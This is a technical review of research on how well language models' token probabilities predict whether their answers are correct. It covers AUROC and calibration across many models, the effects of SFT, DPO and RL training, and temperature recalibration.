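The researchers ran so many tests that some would have passed the usual 0.05 threshold by chance, so they counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0001. The samples were large enough that even a weak signal could pass this stricter threshold. With 3,600 right and 2,400 wrong answers, $\sigma$ is 0.0076, so an AUROC of 0.53 is enough. A significant result therefore means that the scores contain some information, though it may be too little to be useful.

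### Results for the 14 models

Among the ten most accurate models, 99 of the 100 AUROCs were significant, compared with 20 of 40 among the other four. The table shows averages over the five benchmarks and two prompts for both the probability and the logit of the answer letter. OpenAI's service does not return logits.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, probability | AUROC, logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 | n/a |
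| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 0.726 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 | 0.624 |
| Yi 34B | 69.0% | 0.675 | 0.664 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 | n/a |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 | 0.652 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 | 0.689 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 | 0.633 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 0.635 | 0.627 |
| Yi 6B | 52.1% | 0.668 | 0.617 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.7% | 0.601 | 0.580 |
| Falcon 40B | 44.2% | 0.596 | 0.551 |
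| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.573 | 0.559 |
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 | 0.517 |

The correlation between accuracy and the AUROC of the probability was 0.83. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which was not significant (p = 0.47). Plaut and colleagues concluded that as chat models become more capable, their probabilities should get better at predicting correctness but not better calibrated.

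Both halves of that forecast are less certain than the correlations suggest. The 0.83 correlation between accuracy and AUROC depends heavily on the most and least accurate models. Among the eight models with accuracies between 52% and 69%, there is almost no correlation (−0.12). Mixtral, Yi 34B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and SOLAR are almost equally accurate, yet their AUROCs range from 0.599 to 0.757, so something other than accuracy has a large effect. Differences in developers' post-training could be the cause, but the study did not test this. Fourteen models are also too few to establish that calibration error is unrelated to accuracy. A 95% confidence interval around the correlation of −0.21 runs from about −0.67 to 0.36, so calibration error may well fall moderately as accuracy rises.

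The exam results bear on Ma and colleagues' proposal to measure uncertainty from the size of the logits instead of from probabilities. In ten of the twelve open models, the logit was worse than the probability at separating right from wrong answers. The exceptions were Mixtral, where the difference was tiny, and SOLAR. The logit is still informative, but some of that information must be shared with the probability, since a token with a high logit tends to have a high probability too. Showing that the size of the logits adds anything would require combining the two scores.

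### Lucky guesses

Part of the link between accuracy and AUROC follows from arithmetic. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses at random among $m$ options on the rest. Its accuracy $a$ is then $k + g$, where $g = (1-k)/m$ is the share of lucky guesses. Even a score that perfectly separated knowledge from guessing could not tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Known answers would beat every wrong answer and lucky guesses would tie with them, so the highest possible AUROC is

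$$\frac{k + g/2}{a} = 1 - \frac{g}{2a}$$

With four options, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.75 for a model that is right 40% of the time and 0.96 for one that is right 80% of the time. Falcon 7B's accuracy was close to guessing on all five benchmarks, so it had almost no knowledge that its scores could reflect. Its AUROC of 0.518 is therefore poor evidence that post-training destroyed information in those scores. The formula is only a rough guide, because real models also have partial knowledge, for instance when they can rule out two options.

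The same arithmetic may explain most of why the average AUROC was only 0.579 on WinoGrande but between 0.67 and 0.72 on four other benchmarks. Plaut and colleagues found this puzzling and suggest that WinoGrande's questions are designed to trick models. They argue that it is not harder in general, since its average accuracy of 59.3% was similar to that on the other benchmarks. But WinoGrande questions have two options, so guessing alone gets 50%. For a model with 59.3% accuracy, the formula gives a highest possible AUROC of 0.66. For MMLU, which has four options and where the average accuracy was 54.4%, it gives 0.86. GPT-4 Turbo answered 83.7% of the WinoGrande questions correctly and had an AUROC of 0.777 on them.

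### Abstaining with a threshold from 20 questions

To see whether the scores were useful in practice, Plaut and colleagues let the models abstain. A right answer earned one point and an abstention earned none. A wrong answer lost one point in one version of the test and two in the other. They treated an answer as an abstention if its probability fell below a threshold. They chose the threshold that earned the most points on 20 randomly selected questions with known answers, and applied it to the rest.

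The next table shows results for five of the models when a wrong answer lost two points. Scores are points per 100 questions. The last column is calculated from the score and the share of questions the model declined to answer.

| Model | Score when always answering | Score with abstention | Questions declined | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60.0 | 65.2 | 9.6% | 87% | 91% |
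| Llama 3 70B | 35.2 | 46.5 | 42.4% | 78% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.7 | 27.0 | 61.2% | 67% | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B | −24.3 | 10.3 | 52.0% | 59% | 74% |
| Llama 2 7B | −78.5 | −6.6 | 87.3% | 41% | 49% |

Abstaining cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's wrong answers from about 33 to 4 per 100 questions, but it also cut right answers from 67 to 35. That tradeoff is worthwhile only when mistakes are serious enough. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, the model's score rose only from 34.5 to 38.8, and the scores of the two most accurate models barely changed. At that penalty, abstaining raises the expected score only when an answer is more likely wrong than right, and strong models give few such answers.

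The largest improvements in the study are the least impressive, because a model with a negative score can improve just by declining to answer. Falcon 7B went from −112.9 to −2.7 by declining 95% of the questions, but would have scored zero by declining them all. Llama 2 7B and three other models also scored below zero with their thresholds. A fairer baseline is the higher of the scores for always answering and never answering. Against that baseline, GPT-3.5 Turbo still gained 25 points and Llama 3 8B gained 10, while Llama 2 7B lost 6.6.

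Choosing the threshold with half of all the questions, instead of just 20 labelled ones, would have raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score only to 27.6 and GPT-4 Turbo's only to 66.0. Results with ten questions were much less reliable. GPT-4 Turbo gained nothing, and Mixtral scored 4.9, compared with 15.8 using 20 questions. Chance still affects the results at 20, since a sample of that size contains only about three of GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes. The threshold also lowered scores on some individual benchmarks. With the one-point penalty, Mistral 7B's score on ARC-Challenge fell from 41.9 to 35.2. Fitting a threshold is easier than recalibrating the scores, so these results do not show that 20 questions are enough to obtain true probabilities.

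### Medical licensing questions

A second study found similar discrimination on professional exams. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested chat models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination. It compared the probability of the answer token with the confidence the model stated when asked.

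| | Phi-3-Mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.5% | 89% |
| AUROC, token probability | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.52 | 0.68 |

These two models scored the lowest and highest on all three measures. The figures are close to those for general exams, where Llama 3 8B had an AUROC of 0.712 at 58.6% accuracy and GPT-4 Turbo had 0.855 at 86.6%. Token probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence did in every model. This also held for other medical questions in English, Chinese and French, and when the researchers changed the prompts and the sampling temperature.

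Stated confidence predicted correctness poorly, at least partly because it hardly varied. Typical values ran from 90% for Llama 3.1 70B to 100% for GPT-3.5. Token probabilities can be just as inflated and still differ in the third or fourth decimal place, which is enough to rank the answers. In this study they were not well calibrated either and generally tended to be overconfident.

### Overconfidence in a model's own answers

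Researchers had previously tested post-trained models only in the chat format, in which a template marks some text as the user's and some as the assistant's, so they could not tell whether the training or the format caused the poor calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two and found that post-training damages calibration by itself and that the chat template makes it worse. They also found that models were significantly more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the identical answer came from a user, an effect they call ownership bias.

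These findings are compatible with the more hopeful results on exams, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe damage to calibration, which Plaut and colleagues also found to be poor. ECE cannot show whether ownership bias raises confidence in all answers equally, which would leave their order unchanged, or more in wrong answers than in right ones, which would lower the AUROC.

Even the ECE figures in the two studies are not comparable, because Plaut and colleagues counted only the chosen answer and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues counted all four options. Suppose a model always gives its chosen option a probability of 0.96, splits the other 0.04 evenly, and is right 60% of the time. When it is wrong, the other three options are equally likely to be correct. The gap between probability and accuracy is then 0.36 for the chosen option and 0.12 for each of the others, which have a probability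 of 0.013 and are correct 13.3% of the time. The same model therefore has an ECE of 0.36 if only the chosen answer counts and 0.18 if all four options do.

### How the choice of protocol affects AUROC

AUROC avoids that problem but has others. At first, many of Falcon 7B's responses were just a period or an end-of-text token. These counted as wrong and had a confidence score of zero, which inflated AUROC by making wrong answers very easy to identify. Plaut and colleagues traced these responses to a line break at the end of the prompt, which they removed for that model.

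Such failures can have a large effect on AUROC. Imagine a model that gets 250 of 1,000 questions right, and whose probabilities contain no information about correctness. If 300 of its 750 wrong responses have no recognisable answer and score zero, every right answer scores higher than those 300, and higher than the other 450 half the time. The AUROC is then (300 + 225)/750, or 0.70, only because the model failed to follow the format. The problem is negligible in the results for the Yi, Llama 3 and GPT models, because only 50 of their 256,884 responses had no recognisable answer.

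Combining an easy exam with a hard one can inflate AUROC, because the confidence scores may only reflect which exam a question came from. Plaut and colleagues avoided this by calculating AUROC separately for each benchmark and averaging the results, though their aim was to stop the larger benchmarks from dominating. But MMLU itself covers 57 subjects, so some of the discrimination on it may come from the models being both more confident and more accurate in some subjects than in others. That is still useful for deciding which answers to check in a mixed set of questions, but less so when all the questions concern one subject.

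For these reasons, a difference of a few hundredths between the AUROCs in two studies is hard to interpret unless the studies used the same questions and scored the answers the same way. Comparisons within one study are safer. The gaps between GPT-4 Turbo and Falcon 7B, and between token probability and stated confidence on the medical questions, are too large to be explained by such differences in method.

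### Whether fine-tuning distorts or erases the information

Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts the uncertainty information in language models but does not erase it. Their results for the more accurate models support this in the sense that some of the information remains, since an AUROC of 0.8 would be impossible without it.

The results don't show how much information about correctness the models lost in post-training, because the October 2024 version tested only chat models. It relied on earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues, who had studied a single series of models, for the claim that models are well calibrated before fine-tuning. A chat model with an AUROC of 0.70 might have had the same AUROC before post-training, in which case the training changed only the scale of its scores, or it might have had 0.85, in which case the training destroyed much of the information.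 Knowing that the earlier model was better calibrated wouldn't help decide between the two, because calibration can worsen while discrimination improves, as it did in the tests by Terranova and colleagues.

The forecast that discrimination will keep improving also extrapolates from models that are now old. The newest of the 14 date from 2024, and all of them had to give a letter immediately. Current models often write out their reasoning first, which can change what the probability of the final letter measures. Higher accuracy also makes the forecast harder to test, because there are fewer mistakes from which to estimate an AUROC. GPT-4 Turbo answered 95.7% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, leaving about 110 mistakes among 2,590 answers. Isolating the effect of post-training on discrimination requires testing the same model before and after it, with the same questions and scoring.

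## One language model trained in three ways

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes an early before-and-after comparison of this kind. On a subset of MMLU, the pretrained model had an ECE of 0.007, so its probabilities matched its accuracy almost exactly. After post-training with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the ECE was 0.074. Both figures count all four options, not only the chosen answer. The report gives no AUROC for either stage, so it does not show whether post-training also made GPT-4 worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

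### Why next-token training favours calibration

Pretraining minimises log loss, and a miscalibrated model has a higher log loss than it needs to. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.7 on a group of questions and is right on 60% of them. Lowering the 0.7 to 0.6 would reduce its average loss by about 0.023. More generally, take a group with confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$, and multiply the odds of every chosen answer by $e^{\tau}$. The average loss changes by

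$$\log(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}) - a\tau$$

The slope of this expression at $\tau = 0$ is $c - a$. A small cut in confidence therefore lowers the loss when confidence exceeds accuracy, and a small increase lowers it when confidence is below accuracy. When $c = a$, neither change lowers the loss.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove that a model's confidence matches its accuracy at every level if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its log loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn, which is plausible but which they have only partially proved.

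Their theory also covers free text. They sample 50 answers to a question, group them by meaning, and use the share of the largest group as the confidence. To correct this confidence during training, a model would have to predict, before its first word, how likely it is to answer "Paris", in any wording. They therefore expect pretrained models to be calibrated when they can predict their own answers in this way. They see no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, or when a model reasons in writing before it answers, though the theory does not rule it out in either case.

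The results of more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters mostly matched these predictions. Nearly all the pretrained models, even the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The pretrained version and one fine-tuned on examples of good answers were better calibrated than a third version, which was further trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

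For a one-token answer, the share of samples with that answer approximates its probability, so these results also apply to answer-token probabilities. But they concern only calibration and provide little evidence about how well the scores rank answers.

### What training on rewards does to log-odds

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, which does not by itself keep its probabilities calibrated. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and B has 40%, and a right answer earns one point. A model that gives A with probability $p$ and B otherwise earns $0.4 + 0.2p$ points on average, so it does best with $p = 1$, whereas under log loss it would do best with $p = 0.6$. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that maximising expected reward itself pushes a model towards a single outcome.

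Developers usually counter this pressure with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, known as the reference model. For one question, the training then maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the new probability of answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is its probability under the reference model, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the solution in a few steps. The probabilities must add up to one, so a multiplier $\lambda$ enters for that constraint, and setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

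$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

The best probabilities are therefore proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as an update in which the reference model is the prior and the reward supplies the evidence. The formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out. When comparing two answers $a$ and $b$, the constant of proportionality cancels:

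$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} + \frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}$$

The new log-odds are the old ones plus the difference in reward divided by the penalty weight. The effect on the information in the scores depends on how that difference varies from question to question. For a model that answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a statement is true, $\ell$ denotes the reference model's log-odds of "Yes".

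If the reward difference is proportional to $\ell$, say $\kappa\ell$, the new log-odds are $(1 + \kappa/\beta)\,\ell$. Training then acts like a temperature below 1, and dividing the new log-odds by $1 + \kappa/\beta$ undoes it. Rewards for correctness can have nearly this effect. Suppose the reference model is calibrated, and the network cannot tell apart the statements to which it gives the same probability $q$ of being true. "Yes" then earns $q$ points on average and "No" earns $1 - q$, a difference of $2q - 1$, which rises with $\ell$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best solution turns a probability of 0.6 into 0.917, 0.7 into 0.992 and 0.9 into 0.99996. The model becomes sharply overconfident but still ranks the statements in the same order.

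If the reward for "Yes" differs from the reward for "No" by the same amount on every statement, training adds the same offset to all the log-odds. For example, if the reward for "Yes" is 0.2 higher and $\beta = 0.1$, the log-odds rise by 2, and a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.88. The ranking of statements by the probability of "Yes" stays the same, but a ranking by confidence in the chosen answer can get worse, because the offset raises confidence in every "Yes" and lowers confidence in every "No". Subtracting the offset from the log-odds restores the original scores.

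Reward differences can also vary for reasons unrelated to the truth, such as raters liking a certain tone. This adds noise to the log-odds. In the next table, half the statements are true, and the reference log-odds follow a normal distribution with variance 2 and mean 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. These log-odds are perfectly calibrated. The irrelevant reward differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 in every row.

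| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Standard deviation of the noise in the log-odds | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.63 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 0.56 |

A smaller penalty weight magnifies the rewards but not the old log-odds, so the same irrelevant preferences add more noise to the scores. Rescaling the scores cannot remove this noise.

Real training probably mixes all these effects. The formula also describes a perfect solution for questions that have a reward, but networks only approximate that solution and must then generalise to new questions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the penalty is small, a network that cannot reach the perfect solution will tend to concentrate on a few valid answers, although the perfect solution would keep all valid answers in their old proportions.

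### Qwen3-4B after three kinds of training

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) further trained one chat model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, by three methods. They drew 5,000 examples for each of seven tasks and trained for 1,600 steps with each method.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimised the log loss on the correct answers. GRPO, a relative of PPO, sampled eight responses to each prompt and raised the probability of those with above-average reward. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty weight was only 0.001. DPO used the SFT answers as the preferred responses.

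Four of the tasks have a fixed list of labels: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag and AG News (sorting articles by subject). For these, the confidence score was the probability of the chosen label, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the labels added up to 1. The other three were GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TriviaQA with and without supporting documents. For these, the model wrote an answer, and the researchers then asked it to judge whether that answer was correct. The confidence score was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The training data for all three methods included such judgements.

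The last two columns of the table average the published AUROCs over the tasks of each type.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, all tasks | AUROC, label tasks | AUROC, self-judged tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 | 0.795 | 0.822 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 | 0.857 | 0.910 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 | 0.778 | 0.851 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 | 0.791 | 0.777 |

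SFT greatly improved both calibration and discrimination. GRPO left the overall AUROC almost unchanged: it fell slightly on the label tasks and rose on the tasks where GRPO had rewarded the model for judging its own answers correctly. DPO lowered the average AUROC, almost entirely because of GSM8K, where it fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six tasks was 0.812 before DPO and 0.811 after.

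Much of the information in the original scores lay beyond the third decimal place. Xie and colleagues sorted each task's answers by confidence into ten equal groups. On BoolQ, nine of the ten groups had an average confidence of 1.000 before the further training, and the same was true after GRPO and after DPO. The accuracy of the groups still differed:

| Group on BoolQ | Before | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
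| Lowest confidence | 55% | 60% | 58% |
| 2nd | 65% | 72% | 76% |
| 4th | 80% | 85% | 95% |
| 6th | 92% | 96% | 95% |
| 8th | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Highest confidence | 99.7% | 99% | 95% |

Anyone who saw these scores rounded to three decimals would have lost most of the ordering. After DPO, accuracy stopped rising at about the fourth group, so the scores hardly distinguished among the top 70% of answers. Saturation is a possible cause. DPO minimises

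$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. With the value of 0.05 that Xie and colleagues used for $\beta$, the log-odds must move by 44 before $\sigma$ reaches 0.9, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds a probability to exactly 1 long before that. They do not say how many scores were tied, however, so DPO may instead have damaged the order directly.

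With GRPO's penalty weight of 0.001, the optimal solution would be even more extreme. It would raise the log-odds of a statement with a 51% chance of being true by 20, enough for the software to store the statement's probability as 1. The groups on BoolQ were still in order after GRPO, so training must have stopped well short of that solution.

GRPO and DPO both reduced ECE, although Xie and colleagues describe them as making confidence less reliable. They attribute the reduction to accuracy rising while confidence stayed near 1, which narrowed the gap between the two. This explanation fits most of the tasks but not TriviaQA without documents, where GRPO cut ECE from 0.255 to 0.191 and accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points. There, GRPO changed the point at which the model switched from a confident "No" to a confident "Yes". Before GRPO, a group of answers that were right 34% of the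 time had an average confidence of 0.977. Afterwards, a group with 44% accuracy had an average confidence of 0.011, and one with 67% accuracy had 0.959. The reward difference $2q - 1$ changes sign at 50%, so training on correctness should produce a switch near that point.

The researchers also tested four other chat models without training them further. All five models had average AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.81, and most were badly overconfident. GLM-4 9B was an exception, with an ECE of only 0.016 to 0.086 on the label tasks, so post-trained models are not always badly overconfident.

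### Normalising over the candidates

Rescaling the probabilities over the possible answers improved discrimination in most cases. For Qwen3-4B, it raised the average AUROC from 0.755 to 0.806. For Gemma 3 4B, the raw probabilities had little value, with an average AUROC of 0.538, but rescaling raised it to a useful 0.749. On BoolQ, Gemma's raw probabilities had an AUROC of 0.457, so they tended to be slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

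The logarithm of a raw probability is the sum of two parts:

$$\log P(a) = \log\frac{P(a)}{\sum_j P(j)} + \log\sum_j P(j)$$

The last term is the total probability of the listed answers, which depends on how closely the model keeps to the requested format. If this total varies between questions for reasons unrelated to correctness, it adds noise to the score. Unlike noise from irrelevant rewards, this noise is easy to remove, because anyone with the probabilities of all the listed answers can calculate the total.

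Normalising does not always help, although Xie and colleagues describe the gain as consistent. It made almost no difference to GLM-4's average, and it lowered the AUROC of Qwen3 30B on BoolQ from 0.796 to 0.778. A model's failure to keep to the format may sometimes indicate that it is unsure. Plaut and colleagues used raw probabilities in their exam study, so some of their weaker AUROCs might have been higher with normalised scores.

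### Deciding when to look something up

Xie and colleagues tested the scores in practice on TriviaQA by using them to decide when to retrieve documents. The model first answered from memory. If its confidence was below a threshold, the system retrieved documents, had the model answer again, and kept the answer with the higher confidence.

| Model | Threshold | Questions with retrieval | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
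|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 21.5% | 7.9 |
| Original | 0.1 | 25.0% | 9.1 |
| Original | 0.7 | 29.0% | 10.2 |
| Original | 0.9 | 30.6% | 10.6 |
| Original | Always retrieve | 100% | 17.8 |
| After SFT | 0.1 | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| After SFT | 0.2 | 19.4% | 8.3 |
| After SFT | 0.7 | 57.6% | 18.8 |
| After SFT | 0.9 | 83.5% | 19.7 |
| After SFT | Always retrieve | 100% | 19.8 |

With the original model, moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 hardly changed how often the system retrieved documents, because few scores fell between those values. After SFT, the same change raised the retrieval rate from 1.6% to 83.5%. At a threshold of 0.7, the system got 95% of the possible gain while retrieving for 58% of questions.

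Much of this difference comes from the scale of the scores. The original model could still have looked up the 60% of questions with the lowest scores. That might have required a threshold such as 0.99999, and software that kept enough digits to apply it. Based on the accuracies of the ten groups on TriviaQA, the lowest-scoring 60% include 87% of the original model's wrong answers and 93% of the fine-tuned model's, compared with 60% for a random choice. SFT improved the ranking, but by much less than the results for fixed thresholds suggest.

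The fine-tuned model also gained slightly more accuracy at a similar retrieval rate. It gained 8.3 points by retrieving for 19.4% of questions, while the original gained 7.9 points by retrieving for 21.5%. This comparison is still approximate because the two models start from slightly different accuracies.

### Whether SFT recovered the information or taught it

Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through GRPO when Xie and colleagues started, and they had no earlier version to compare it with, so they could not measure the effect of that stage. Their experiment therefore does not establish their conclusion that SFT restores the reliable confidence that reinforcement learning had damaged. Further GRPO lowered ECE and left AUROC about the same, which is weak support for the idea that such training keeps eroding the information about correctness.

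The improvement in calibration after SFT is not surprising. Recalibrating the original model on part of the same labelled data might have removed much of its ECE while leaving its AUROC close to 0.806, though the researchers did not test this. The rise in AUROC to 0.879 is more interesting because it means that SFT changed the order of the scores.

The new order may come from knowledge that the model already had but its scores no longer reflected, or from something it learned during SFT. The training included the right labels for thousands of questions from the same benchmarks, and examples of the model's own answers, each labeled right or wrong. On HellaSwag, accuracy rose from 80% to 91%, so the model learned something about the task. On TriviaQA without documents, accuracy fell slightly while AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.908. The model became better at judging its answers without getting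 more of them right, but 5,000 training examples could have taught it to do that.

GRPO and DPO used labels from the same data but didn't produce the same improvement, so access to labels cannot be the whole explanation. The type of training probably matters, as the theory predicts. But the methods also differed in their settings, and DPO's rejected response for mathematics and trivia questions was an empty string, so those pairs taught the model to prefer a right answer over no answer, not over a wrong one.

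One way to distinguish recovery from learning would be to fine-tune a model on some tasks and measure its AUROC on others, but this study used all seven of its tasks in training.

### Alignment that can and cannot be recalibrated

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, did test fine-tuned models on a benchmark outside the training data, but they measured only calibration and accuracy. They took four models that had been trained on human preferences and fine-tuned them on the right answers to 3,000 multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks, including MMLU. They then tested the models on other questions from those benchmarks and on the outside benchmark, ARC-Challenge.

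| Model | ECE, same benchmarks | ECE, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 → 0.024 | 0.121 → 0.069 | 78% → 80% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 → 0.038 | 0.085 → 0.033 | 52% → 62% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 → 0.054 | 0.133 → 0.023 | 66% → 71% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 → 0.065 | 0.132 → 0.042 | 76% → 79% |

The better calibration carried over to ARC-Challenge, so the models had not just memorised facts about the training questions. Without AUROCs, it is unclear whether their ranking of answers improved there too. Xiao and colleagues selected these models for their bad calibration, and left out the official Llama 3.1 8B because its calibration was already decent. A single fitted temperature more than halved the ECE of three of the four models on the original benchmarks.

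Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a model favours one response more strongly than people do. This can follow from the formula for reward training. Suppose 70% of people prefer one response to another. Reward models usually turn such a preference into a reward difference equal to its log-odds, here 0.85. If the reference model gave the two responses equal probability and the penalty weight is 0.1, the trained model will choose the preferred response in 99.98% of choices between the two. They argue that the same effect extends to exam questions, where models put nearly all their probability on one letter, whether or not it is correct.

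They also divide models into two groups by comparing their accuracy with $A^*$, the highest accuracy that a given kind of language model can reach with an ECE of zero. A model below $A^*$ is "calibratable", meaning that training can remove its calibration error without making it less accurate. A model above $A^*$ is "non-calibratable", because by definition it must have some calibration error. They prove that for any accuracy $A$ there is a model whose ECE, counting all the options, is at most $2\,|A^* - A|$, but nobody knows how to calculate $A^*$ for a real network. Fine-tuning improved calibration without reducing accuracy, so they infer that preference-trained models are usually calibratable.

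To study models above the threshold, the researchers fine-tuned more heavily, training on the text of the questions as well as the answers and adding a term that penalised calibration error. The Llama model's accuracy on the original benchmarks rose from 62% to 83%, and its ECE was 0.090, compared with 0.024 after the lighter fine-tuning. On ARC-Challenge, both versions had an accuracy of 80%, so the additional gain was specific to the benchmarks used in training. When the researchers trained on the calibration term alone, ECE fell almost to zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, the level of random guessing on questions with four options.

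"Non-calibratable" describes the probabilities the network itself produces. A user with enough labelled questions could still recalibrate them, but Xiao and colleagues did not measure how well these probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones.

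## Correcting overconfidence with a single fitted temperature

If post-training multiplies all of a model's log-odds by the same factor, dividing by that factor restores the original scores. An early experiment suggested that real training can come close to this. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) briefly examined a model that Anthropic had trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless. Its answer probabilities were badly calibrated, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on three tests. With two answer options, this changes a probability of 0.99 to 0.86.

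The same temperature worked on all three tests, so the distortion seems to have been similar across them. The evidence consists of calibration curves and does not include AUROC. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature could not correct.

### GPT-4.1 choosing puzzle pieces

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports a much higher temperature in a study of a puzzle game. A person sees a target pattern and describes the next piece, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 tries to pick it from 24 similar pieces that the person cannot see. The descriptions are often vague, and several pieces may fit "the pink piece". The researchers marked by hand which piece the person had meant. GPT-4.1 placed a piece on 554 turns and chose the right one on 296 of them (53.4%).

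OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens at the point where the model named its piece. For the raw score, the researchers added up the probabilities of tokens naming the same piece and rescaled the totals over the pieces in the list. For the corrected score, they gave each missing piece a fixed low score, so that all 24 pieces had one, and divided all the scores by a single temperature before the softmax. They used a temperature of 16.5, which minimised the log loss on a separate development set.

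The model was also asked, in a separate call, to state a probability for each of the 24 pieces. The last row of the table is a calculated baseline that assigns every placement the overall accuracy as its probability.

| Confidence in the placed piece | Mean | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 0.973 | 0.442 | 0.439 | 0.644 |
| Token probability, temperature 16.5 | 0.531 | 0.157 | 0.271 | 0.623 |
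| Stated probability | 0.547 | 0.152 | 0.253 | 0.648 |
| 0.534 for every placement | 0.534 | 0 | 0.249 | 0.5 |

The correction removed the average overconfidence and cut the Brier score by more than a third, but the corrected probabilities still did worse than the constant forecast, which scores 0.534 × 0.466 = 0.249. Setting the constant exactly would require knowing the accuracy in advance, but an estimate off by five percentage points would add only 0.0025 to its score. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected Brier score runs from 0.25 to 0.30, so the true gap may be small, but there is no sign that the corrected probabilities beat the constant.

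The mean confidence of 0.531 almost equals the accuracy, yet the ECE is 0.157. The corrected scores must therefore be too high for some placements and too low for others, and this remaining calibration error outweighs the information they carry. Platt scaling or isotonic regression might remove more of this error, but the gain would be small. If the log-odds of right and wrong placements followed two normal distributions with the same spread, perfect recalibration of a score with an AUROC of 0.623 would lower the Brier score only to about 0.237.

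### How missing log-probabilities affect the correction

The correction also changed the order of the placements. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.52 between the raw and corrected scores. Poelitz and colleagues explain that the corrected score depends on how many pieces appeared among the top 20 tokens.

For example, suppose pieces missing from the list get a score 100 below the top piece's. On turn A, the list contains one other piece, scoring 10 below the top piece. On turn B, it contains five others, each scoring 15 below the top piece.

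| Turn | Raw probability of the top piece | Probability at temperature 16.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99995 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.999998 | 0.33 |

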